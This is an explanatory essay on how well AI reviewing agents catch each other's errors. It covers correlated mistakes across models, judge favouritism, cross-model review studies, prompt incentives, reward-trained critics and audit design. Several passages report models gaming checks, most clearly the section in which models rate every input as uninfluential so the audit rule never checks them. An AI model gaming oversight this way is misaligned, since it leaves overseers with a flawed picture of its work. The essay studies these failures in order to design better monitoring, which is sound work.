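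Assigned dissent may still be better than none. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a research summary by Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't.

It is unclear how much of this applies to agents, because part of the human effect may depend on what listeners believe about the speaker. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment designed to isolate this, in which the dissenter made identical arguments whether the dissent was sincere or assigned. An agent sees only its teammates' text, so a developer could remove any sign that an objection was assigned. Nemeth's team also counted solutions rather than errors caught in finished work.

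Another advantage of sincere dissenters probably carries over to AI agents. People who really disagree usually have a reason, so their objections are some evidence of a problem. Objections from an agent that was told to object, as in the devil's-advocate method that M3MAD-Bench tested, provide no such evidence. An instruction to look for errors and report only those it can support would at least let the agent report none.

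Human users may also dismiss a good objection as role-play if they read in the team's report that one agent had to argue against the conclusion.

### Documents, tools and training

An agent becomes more expert than its teammates when it can use information or abilities that they lack. In the Lost at Sea experiment by Pappu and colleagues, a single document made one agent the expert. When the material is too long to include in full, retrieval software can search it and add relevant passages to the agent's context.

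The team then has to use what the expert knows, which is hard for people as well as agents. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that a group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. A reviewing agent with its own documents should therefore probably quote the passage behind each objection, so that the other agents can examine the passage instead of weighing one opinion against several.

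Experiments on debate give some further support for dividing information. Ferreira and colleagues note that earlier studies found the clearest benefits of debate when the participants had different information. They suggest that different tools or information could create diversity that prompts cannot, but they did not test this.

Tools can give an agent abilities as well as facts. For example, a reviewer that can run a program can check sums the way Liu's program did.

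Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, can change what the model knows, depending on the examples. *The Chameleon's Limit* found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on literary characters cut its coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, meaning the characters it played became more alike. Hu and colleagues trained models on the models' own best persona-guided answers, which kept the improvements in style and safety without the loss of accuracy. That method uses no outside text, so it can't teach a model a new tax rule. Training on recent tax rulings might, but neither study tested anything like that.

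None of these persona experiments compared a job title with the documents that a person in that job would use. A researcher could make this comparison by planting errors in company reports, including some detectable only with the current tax rules, and giving the reports to four copies of one model. One copy would get the label "tax lawyer", one the rules, one both and one neither. Comparing their catch rates and false-alarm rates would show how much the label adds for a reviewer that already has the rules.

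## Do different models make different mistakes?

Different models make partly different mistakes. They share far more errors than they would by chance, but usually fewer than copies of one model do. A reviewer with a different base model can therefore find errors that a same-model reviewer would miss, though the reviewer's skill at reviewing may matter even more.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second review

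Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the errors in a document. If their misses are independent, both miss q² of the errors. If their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

If each reviewer misses 40% of errors (q = 0.4) and their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), the pair catches 84%. With r = 0.5, it catches 72%. With r = 1, both reviewers miss the same errors, so the pair catches 60%, no more than either would alone. Adding the second reviewer raises the share of errors caught by (1 − r)·q(1 − q), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain compared with no correlation.

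Researchers often describe a larger panel by its effective number of raters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their errors. The result is the number of independent raters whose average rating would be equally precise. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 3.6 independent raters. Adding more raters cannot raise the effective number above 1/r, which is 5 in this case.

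The effective number applies to averaged ratings and doesn't show how many errors the whole panel will miss. If three reviewers each miss half the errors, and no two reviewers' misses are correlated, their effective number is 3, but all three could miss anywhere from none to a quarter of the same errors.

### How often models agree on a wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. For each pair, they measured how often the two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13%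 for random choice.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would probably agree more than 33% of the time. But the measure can help estimate how many errors a reviewer would miss. Suppose a reviewer checks an answer by working out its own, and objects if the two differ. It will approve a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. If it fails on half of the questions the author got wrong, and picks the author's answer in 60% of those cases, it will miss 30% of the author's errors.

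Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

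Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers every question, including those the models got right. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure removes the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, suppose two models each get 70% of questions right, and each question has three wrong options. Independent models would both be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3), so they would agree on 52% by chance. If the models agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

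More capable models were more similar by this measure too. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B's 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues still found this pattern after adjusting for accuracy. A developer therefore can't rule out favouritism just by using a different model as the judge.

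Most of those models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges read 400 pairs of answers and chose the better one in each.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
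| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors overlapped so much that they count as only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still the most accurate of the four, because each model made so few errors. Two judges that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, are both wrong on about 5% of the pairs, compared with about 16% for two judges that each err 34% of the time with a correlation of 0.20. An excellent reviewer that makes some of the same mistakes as the author can therefore be much more useful than a mediocre one that doesn't.

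Mixing strong and weak models made the panel's errors more independent, but the effect on the accuracy of its verdicts depended on the task. On a second benchmark, about the safety of answers, the strongest models had a smaller advantage, and the mixed panel's vote was the most accurate (71.3%).

Errors in the benchmark's answer key may explain part of the correlation of 0.56. If the key is wrong about a pair, accurate judges will all disagree with it and seem to share an error. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly corrupting up to 10% of the key hardly changed the correlation among the open models. But the strongest judges make few errors of their own, so mistakes in the key could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

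People who treat correlated votes as independent will be too confident in the result. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 pairs and tested whether a panel of ten open judges significantly preferred the better answers. The preference was significant in 79% of the sets when they counted every vote as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items but were right on only 91% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

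Kohli gives effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on this test and two related ones, which suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do. The comparison favours people, because the correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

### Twenty-seven students and forty-eight agents

Software engineers argued about correlated errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, two or more of three versions will fail together in only about three cases in a million.

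*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The researchers had 27 students at two American universities write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

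The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one student remembered that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees.

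Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suggested, among other explanations, that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also cautioned that N-version programming might still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

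Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed, a much higher share than among the students' programs. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

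The failures were more similar than that ratio suggests. The 21 programs that failed at least once make 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed exactly the same tests. Many of these identical failures came from different agents working in different languages.

One geometric mistake caused most of the shared failures. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all of them and can be much larger.

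The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but their circumcircle, which passes through all three, has a radius of 13. If the condition limits the radius to 6, a program that uses the circumcircle will wrongly report that the points don't fit. For many other triangles, the circumcircle is the smallest circle that contains the points, which probably helped the program pass the first 200 tests. A reviewing agent that also thought of the circumcircle would see nothing wrong with the code.

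Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues simulated majority votes for all 17,296 possible teams of three programs. The mean number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team, and 68% of teams never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined. Those 47 averaged about 173 failures each, so for a typical program the reduction was closer to a quarter than to two thirds. If two programs in a team of three make the mistake of using the circumcircle, they will outvote the correct one.

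Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 models. They counted a program as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

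Varying the prompt barely changed how much the failures overlapped, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. This fits the finding that agents with more varied personas did not disagree more in debates.

Stronger models made more distinctive errors in this study, which conflicts with the results of Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues. The type of task may explain the disagreement. Weak programming models may all overlook the same simple cases, while the few multiple-choice questions that strong models still get wrong may be misleading. The 12 models were also well behind the frontier, and the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested had highly correlated errors. Shared errors may therefore not become less of a problem as models improve.

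### Making one model err differently

In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues tried to reduce shared errors without a second model. They had a model turn plain-English requirements into formal specifications, which are logical statements that software can check a program against.

One task was to find the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that one model wrote, five were correct, but eight made the same mistake of allowing the answer −1 even when the list contained such a number. Choosing the most common version would therefore have selected a wrong one.

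For each task, the researchers built two artificial notations whose structures differed too much for the model to simply translate formulas between them. The model wrote the specification separately in each, and the system accepted it only if a logic program proved that the two versions meant the same thing. The proportion of accepted specifications that were correct was 12.0% higher than with the best alternative method on one benchmark and 42.9% higher on another.

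A model's repeated mistakes therefore aren't entirely fixed, and forcing it to take a different route can reveal some of them. But the method depends on proving that two formal statements are equivalent, so it wouldn't help with most of the prose in an annual report.

### Reviewing with a second model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested cross-model review directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions. The reviewer was Claude itself in some conditions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in others.

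Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together matched 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 56.7%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (adjusted p = 0.006). In the mixed pair, Claude's review matched 56 errors and GPT-5.4's matched 64, with 35 in common. Their misses had a correlation of about 0.3, so the pair matched fewer errors than the roughly 64% expected if the misses had been independent.

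GPT-5.4 may have helped because it missed different errors or because it was a better reviewer, and we can't tell which from this experiment. On the 29 items where no session had failed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 matched 52% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 57%, a difference that is not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.184).

A reviewer from a different model family did not always do better than one from the same family. Gemini Flash had an F1 of 0.240 and GPT-5.4 had 0.323 when they also saw the original request, while Claude had 0.286 in a fresh session without it. A developer should probably choose a strong reviewer from the author's model family over a weak one from another.

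The best reviewer may also depend on the type of work. Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on code (0.407 against 0.372), while GPT-5.4 did much better on documents (0.421 against 0.245). Song did not test these differences for significance. Models also have different gaps in their knowledge. About 9% of the false alarms from GPT and Gemini seemed to come from such gaps, and most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist.

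There are several reasons to treat the 14-point advantage of the mixed pair cautiously:

- Song excluded 14 failed calls and one run of Claude's self-reviews that might not have been unedited model output. The remaining records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output to check them against.
- The headline figures come from a favourable set of runs. Across all runs, mixed pairs matched between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of fresh Claude reviews matched between 30.0% and 42.7%.
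- The material was in Korean, and the scoring software relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main run were in English. The software may have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.
- Song is the only author, and nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand.

The experiment also tested having Claude review its own work. Its F1 was 0.286 when it reviewed in a fresh session and 0.271 when it reviewed in the conversation where it had written the work, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is also imperfect because only the reviewer in the original conversation could see the request. A small effect is not surprising, since the model has the same blind spots in a fresh session.

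A second round of review in the original conversation lowered F1 to 0.217, significantly below the score for a single review in a fresh session. According to an earlier report by Song on the same experiments, the extra round increased false alarms by 62% without catching more errors. Asking a model to look again may make it more likely to report problems that aren't there, and a new session at least avoids building on the objections already in the conversation.

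More favourable evidence for combining models comes from medicine. In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening towards Automated Systematic Reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) had several inexpensive models judge which studies belonged in 28 medical reviews. Averaging the models' scores worked better than using any one model alone, and better overall than having them debate or having another model adjudicate. In theory, averaging could cut the screening work by up to 68% while still finding 95% of the relevant studies. The researchers credit the models' diversity, though averaging several models also takes more computation than running one.

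### Independence on an organisation chart

Human institutions usually judge a checker's independence by who employs, manages and pays the checker. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, has three criteria: technical, managerial and financial independence. A checker that meets all three criteria uses its own staff to assess the work, and the developer does not control its management or budget.

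Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two organisations can meet all three criteria and still share blind spots, because they may use the same model or models with very similar training. Suppose a company uses a model to draft its accounts, and its audit firm uses the same model to check them. The audit firm has its own staff, managers and income. But if the model misreads a clause in a lease while drafting, it may well misread it again during the audit.

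To make this precise, let b be the chance that the author makes an error in a particular case, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all cases, the share in which an error gets through is

average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when the author and the checker struggle with the same cases. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The author makes errors in 2% of the easy cases and 18% of the hard ones, or 10% on average. The checker misses 10% of the errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones, or 30% on average. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that errors get through in 3% of cases, but the true figure is 4.6%.

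Ghanem proposes measuring a reviewer's independence from an author by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted by someone else. If the reviewer misses 40% of the author's errors but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the reviewer is much worse at catching this author's errors than its results on planted errors suggest. Experiments that use only planted errors can't measure this ratio.

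Using a different vendor's model reduces shared mistakes but may not eliminate them, because vendors train on much of the same public text. Ordinary software tools avoid this shared training, but they don't check whether the specification itself is right, so Ghanem would leave authority over specifications with people.

Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. Someone who reads a model's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt its assumptions, much as a nurse does when primed before checking a medication. Ghanem therefore recommends that people judge for themselves first.

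Ghanem hypothesizes that models used to write, defend and attack software fail together across all three roles, but nobody has yet measured this. The narrower point about standards is already persuasive, given how often separately built models make the same mistakes. An audit firm that wants to show its independence should at least disclose which models it and its client used, and ideally measure how often its own model misses errors that the client's model makes.

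## Can agents be given incentives of their own?

Developers can give a reviewing agent something like an incentive through training, because rewards in training change the model itself. Promises and threats in a prompt can change what a model reports, but there is little sign that they make it more careful or better at finding errors.

### When extra care is worthwhile

Suppose a reviewer has read an annual report once and is deciding whether to check the figures again. A second check takes an hour, which she values at $60, and lowers her chance of missing a serious error from 5% to 2%. If a miss would cost her $1,000 in lost bonuses and future work, the second check saves her $30 on average and isn't worth her time. If a miss would cost her $5,000, the check saves her $150 on average and is worth doing.

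A reviewer who considers only her own interests will therefore take extra care when

Δp × L > c

Here Δp is the added chance of avoiding a miss, L is what a miss costs her, and c is the cost of the care. In the example, the second check becomes worthwhile once a miss costs more than $2,000.

Many people take more care than this because they are conscientious. But the condition helps explain why penalties often fail. If only one miss in ten is discovered, a $5,000 penalty costs the reviewer an average of $500 per miss, which is too little to make her check again.

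### Paying auditors to tell the truth

The best evidence that incentives change how people check comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to submit an audit every year from an auditor they chose and paid themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, which was less than the required samples cost to take, so auditors were probably making up some readings.

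Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They made several changes at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
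- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, and the rest earned 40,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat visits found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat visits did. The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest firms.

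Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, a cut of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Part of the gap comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from plants far above them. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors a state-wide rule in 2015.

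The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend when accuracy pay began in the second year. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the comparison is not experimental.

The care condition suggests that the pay wasn't enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visiting a plant and taking proper samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring. Moving from the least accurate quarter to the most accurate half earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit. Auditors who started taking samples presumably had other reasons too, such as fear of losing their certification or their place in the scheme. Once an auditor had taken the samples, though, reporting them truthfully cost nothing extra, so even a small bonus could have helped.

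These auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and the new system gave them reasons to measure it and report what they found. An incentive helps less when a reviewer lacks the skill to find the error.

### Promising a model money

The easiest way to imitate an incentive in an agent team is to write it into the prompt. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) did this with 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models attempted eight small tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting the zeros in a grid and solving a 6 × 6 sudoku.

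The models' average accuracy was 68.1% when they were told there was no payment and 68.6% when they were offered $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling them that they were human participants made no difference either. Each average covers 3,680 answers, so the experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two, but not a large one. Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages don't depend on them. Wynn and colleagues promised debating agents a payoff, which also had no significant effect.

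Belotti and colleagues argue that models "have no effort margin to adjust" because each query triggers a fixed process, whatever the prompt says about money. If so, the care condition doesn't apply to models, since they never decide whether extra care is worth the effort.

This argument is too strong for models that reason before answering, because they can vary how much they reason. The experiment left little room for this, since it set reasoning effort to high wherever that was adjustable and counted any answer that needed more than 2,048 tokens as wrong. Some tasks also left no room for improvement, since every model got every addition problem right. A longer task with a generous token limit would better test whether a promised reward makes a model work harder.

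### Bonuses and threats can increase unsupported reports

In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) found that incentives in a prompt can strongly affect what a model reports. They asked models to label people in short texts using only what the text stated or clearly implied. One text said that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The correct label for her occupation was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes used outside information about the singer and chose "entertainment".

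The researchers repeated the test with 995 famous names, adding different sentences to the prompt. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, Luna gave a remembered but unsupported label for famous names than for invented ones.

| Added sentence | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Annotators with low accuracy are removed | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
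| Bonus for every specific label | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| The person may only share a famous name | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The bonus paid for any label other than "cannot determine", correct or not, so it rewarded the mistake that the researchers were measuring. A bonus for correct labels, including correct uses of "cannot determine", might have had a different effect.

The threat is more worrying because it did include a request for accuracy. It may have backfired because nearly all the labels that the text didn't support were still true of the famous person. An auditor needs to distinguish between true claims and supported ones, since a claim in a report can be true even though the company's records don't support it.

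A reminder that the person might merely share a famous name worked much better than the threat. Developers may therefore improve a reviewing agent more by telling it exactly what counts as an error than by telling it what it will lose by missing one. However, the reminder also lowered Luna's accuracy on gender from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts that gave clear evidence of it.

By contrast, the other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost never gave remembered labels for occupation, age or country, with or without an incentive. On gender, which all three models often guessed from the name, Claude chose "cannot determine" 86% of the time with no incentive and 81% under the threat. This rose to 93% with the bonus, even though the bonus rewarded the opposite.

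Praise can have similar effects. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same mathematics problems with prompts that praised either caution or confidence. The model gave eight confident wrong answers when prompts praised confidence and four when they praised caution. Accuracy was the same under both prompts at the medium reasoning setting. At the high setting, the model got 19 of 24 problems right with praise for caution and 16 with praise for confidence, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

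The model also wrote about 550 more characters of hidden reasoning when the prompt praised caution. This is weak evidence that wording can affect something like effort, contrary to what Belotti and colleagues argue. Wording more clearly affected how readily the model committed to an answer, which resembles the difference between a lenient reviewer and a ruthless one.

### Avoiding a check by staying silent

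An incentive can also depend on which reports someone will check. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of the input influenced the answer. In a question about hiring, for example, a model might rate the candidates' race, punctuality and experience. To check a rating, the researchers changed that part of the input three times and counted how often the answer changed. The penalty was the squared difference between the rating and this measured influence.

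With a limited budget, a developer might check mainly the parts that the model rated as important. This rewards the model for giving low ratings. Suppose changing any one part would alter the answer half the time. An honest rating of 0.5 still loses 1/12 of a point on average when someone checks it, because three trials can't come out at exactly half. A rating of 0 would lose 1/3 of a point on average in a check, but this rule never checks a part rated 0. A model that rates everything 0 therefore avoids all penalties.

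Making some of the checks random solves this. If a share α of them are random, a model that rates everything 0 loses an average of α/3 for each check in the budget, while an honest one loses 1/12, so honesty is the better choice if α is more than 1/4. A smaller share is enough for parts that nearly always affect the answer, since the three trials then vary less. In Zhang and colleagues' data, making 10% of the checks random was enough on almost all questions. The repeat visits in Gujarat worked in much the same way, because auditors couldn't avoid them by reporting low pollution.

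This matters for agent teams because a developer may check only the errors a reviewing agent reports. Those checks reveal false alarms but not misses, so an agent that reports nothing will have a perfect record. To find misses, someone has to recheck a random sample of the work the agent approved.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether five Qwen and DeepSeek models would exploit the rule. They told the models to maximise their reward and gave them a list of possible ratings. When the list showed the expected reward for each option, the models overwhelmingly rated everything 0 if the checks followed their ratings, and rated honestly if the checks were random. When they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule, they adapted much less.

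The result with listed rewards is less impressive than it sounds, because the prompt also told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown, so they only had to find the largest number. In longer games with a running score, models moved towards hiding influential parts when the checks followed their ratings, but Zhang and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

These experiments make sense together if a model treats a stated incentive mainly as an instruction. Belotti and colleagues' prompts already asked for the most accurate answer, so offering $0.50 for a correct one added nothing. Wang and Song's bonus amounted to an instruction to prefer specific labels, which conflicted with the instruction to use only the text, and Luna partly followed the bonus. When a prompt lists rewards and includes an instruction to choose the highest, the model has even less to work out. None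 of these prompts gave a model new knowledge, and promising money or promotion, or threatening legal trouble, is unlikely to do so either.

### Training a critic with rewards

Reinforcement learning rewards a model by having another system score its answers, then adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This doesn't require the model to know or care about the scores. A human auditor may read a report carefully because missing an error in it would cost her money, whereas a trained critic has nothing at stake in any particular review and works in whatever way earned high scores during training.

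In 2024, OpenAI used this approach to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looked for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. People inserted bugs into some of the code so that the trainers had known errors for the critic to find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist, so a reward for catching errors needs to come with a penalty for false reports.

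In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) combined soundness and substance in one reward. They collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 machine-learning papers, most from human reviewers and the rest from a language model. GPT-5.4 judged whether each criticism was sound (factually correct) and substantive (raising serious doubt about a main claim). It rated only 27% as both and 45% as unsound.

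The critic was a small model, Qwen3-4B, which first learned to imitate the good criticisms. It then wrote complete reviews, and the reward for each was the review's F1 score, with the catch rate measured against the good criticisms already collected for that paper.

For example, suppose a paper has six known serious problems. A critic that reports only one, correctly, earns 0.29. A critic that reports all six along with 14 false alarms earns 0.46. A critic that makes six criticisms and gets four right earns 0.67. The reward therefore discourages critics from reporting too few problems or raising too many false alarms.

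Ryu and colleagues also trained versions without some parts of the reward. The first row of the table shows the model before any training.

| Version | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3% | 29.6% | 0.112 |
| Full reward | 47.4% | 51.4% | 0.451 |
| No reward for finding known problems | 65.0% | 10.3% | 0.132 |
| No penalty for unsound criticisms | 13.1% | 53.0% | 0.176 |
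| No penalty for trivial criticisms | 52.8% | 35.2% | 0.361 |

Training with the full reward raised both precision and the catch rate, so PaperCritic seems to have become better at telling good criticisms from bad ones, not just to be objecting more often. None of the prompt experiments clearly produced that improvement.

It also had a higher F1 than Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model that scored 0.391. But Opus found 74% of the known problems, so Opus would be the better choice where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

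Some of the improvement carried over to other kinds of review. After PaperCritic was trained on papers alone, its catch rate rose from 15% to 37% on legal contracts and from 9% to 17% on code, with slightly higher precision on both. It still missed most of the problems in both.

The main weakness of this evidence is its heavy dependence on GPT-5.4, which labelled the criticisms, supplied the judgements used to train the soundness scorer, and graded the main results. PaperCritic may partly have learned to write criticisms that GPT-5.4 rates highly. It kept its lead when Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading, which eases this concern, but the list of known problems still came from GPT-5.4's labels. On a sample of 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4 agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

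A critic trained this way also depends heavily on the quality of its scorer. When Ryu and colleagues used a weaker model to judge soundness during training, precision fell by 27 percentage points and the catch rate by 18.

### One developer, two rewards

A developer that trains both the author and the reviewer can still reward them for different things. In Gujarat, a new system paid all its auditors from one central fund, and they reported more truthfully than auditors paid by the plants they audited. Their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plants. PaperCritic's incentives are independent in the same sense, because its reward did not depend on whether the paper's authors liked the review.

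In most role-playing teams, the author and the reviewer don't have separate incentives. If one model plays both, the same training rewards shaped both, and calling the reviewer an independent auditor in the prompt doesn't change that. For example, if training favoured answers that users liked, the reviewer may be as inclined to please as the author is.

Separate models may not have independent incentives either. If a developer trains an author and a reviewer together and rewards both whenever a customer accepts their report, the reviewer gains when the customer overlooks an error, just as the author does. The developer may also want reports to go out quickly, and so choose a reward that discourages the reviewer from objecting.

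Giving the author and reviewer opposing rewards can still fail if the same model assigns both. If that model wrongly treats a customer's deposit as revenue on the day it arrives, training will reward the author for recording deposits this way and penalise the reviewer for objecting. The reviewer therefore has an incentive to catch only the errors that the scoring model detects. Using a different scoring model for the reviewer would help, but only partly, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

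A better option is to base some of the reviewer's reward on evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as bank records, test results or errors a person has confirmed. The people who checked the auditors in Gujarat returned to the plants and remeasured the pollution, which was much more informative than judging whether the reported figures looked plausible.

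## Does liability have a counterpart in an agent team?

Liability has no counterpart inside an agent team, but it can apply to the company that deploys one. The company may have to pay for errors the agents miss, which gives it a reason to check their work properly. The agents have nothing to lose from a lawsuit. Some legal scholars and AI researchers want to change this by making agents, or legal entities that agents run, answerable for harm.

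### What liability does for an audit

Suppose a bank lends a company $5 million after reading its audited accounts. The accounts list inventory that doesn't exist, and the company goes bankrupt. If the bank can show that the audit firm was negligent, a court may order the firm to cover some of the loss.

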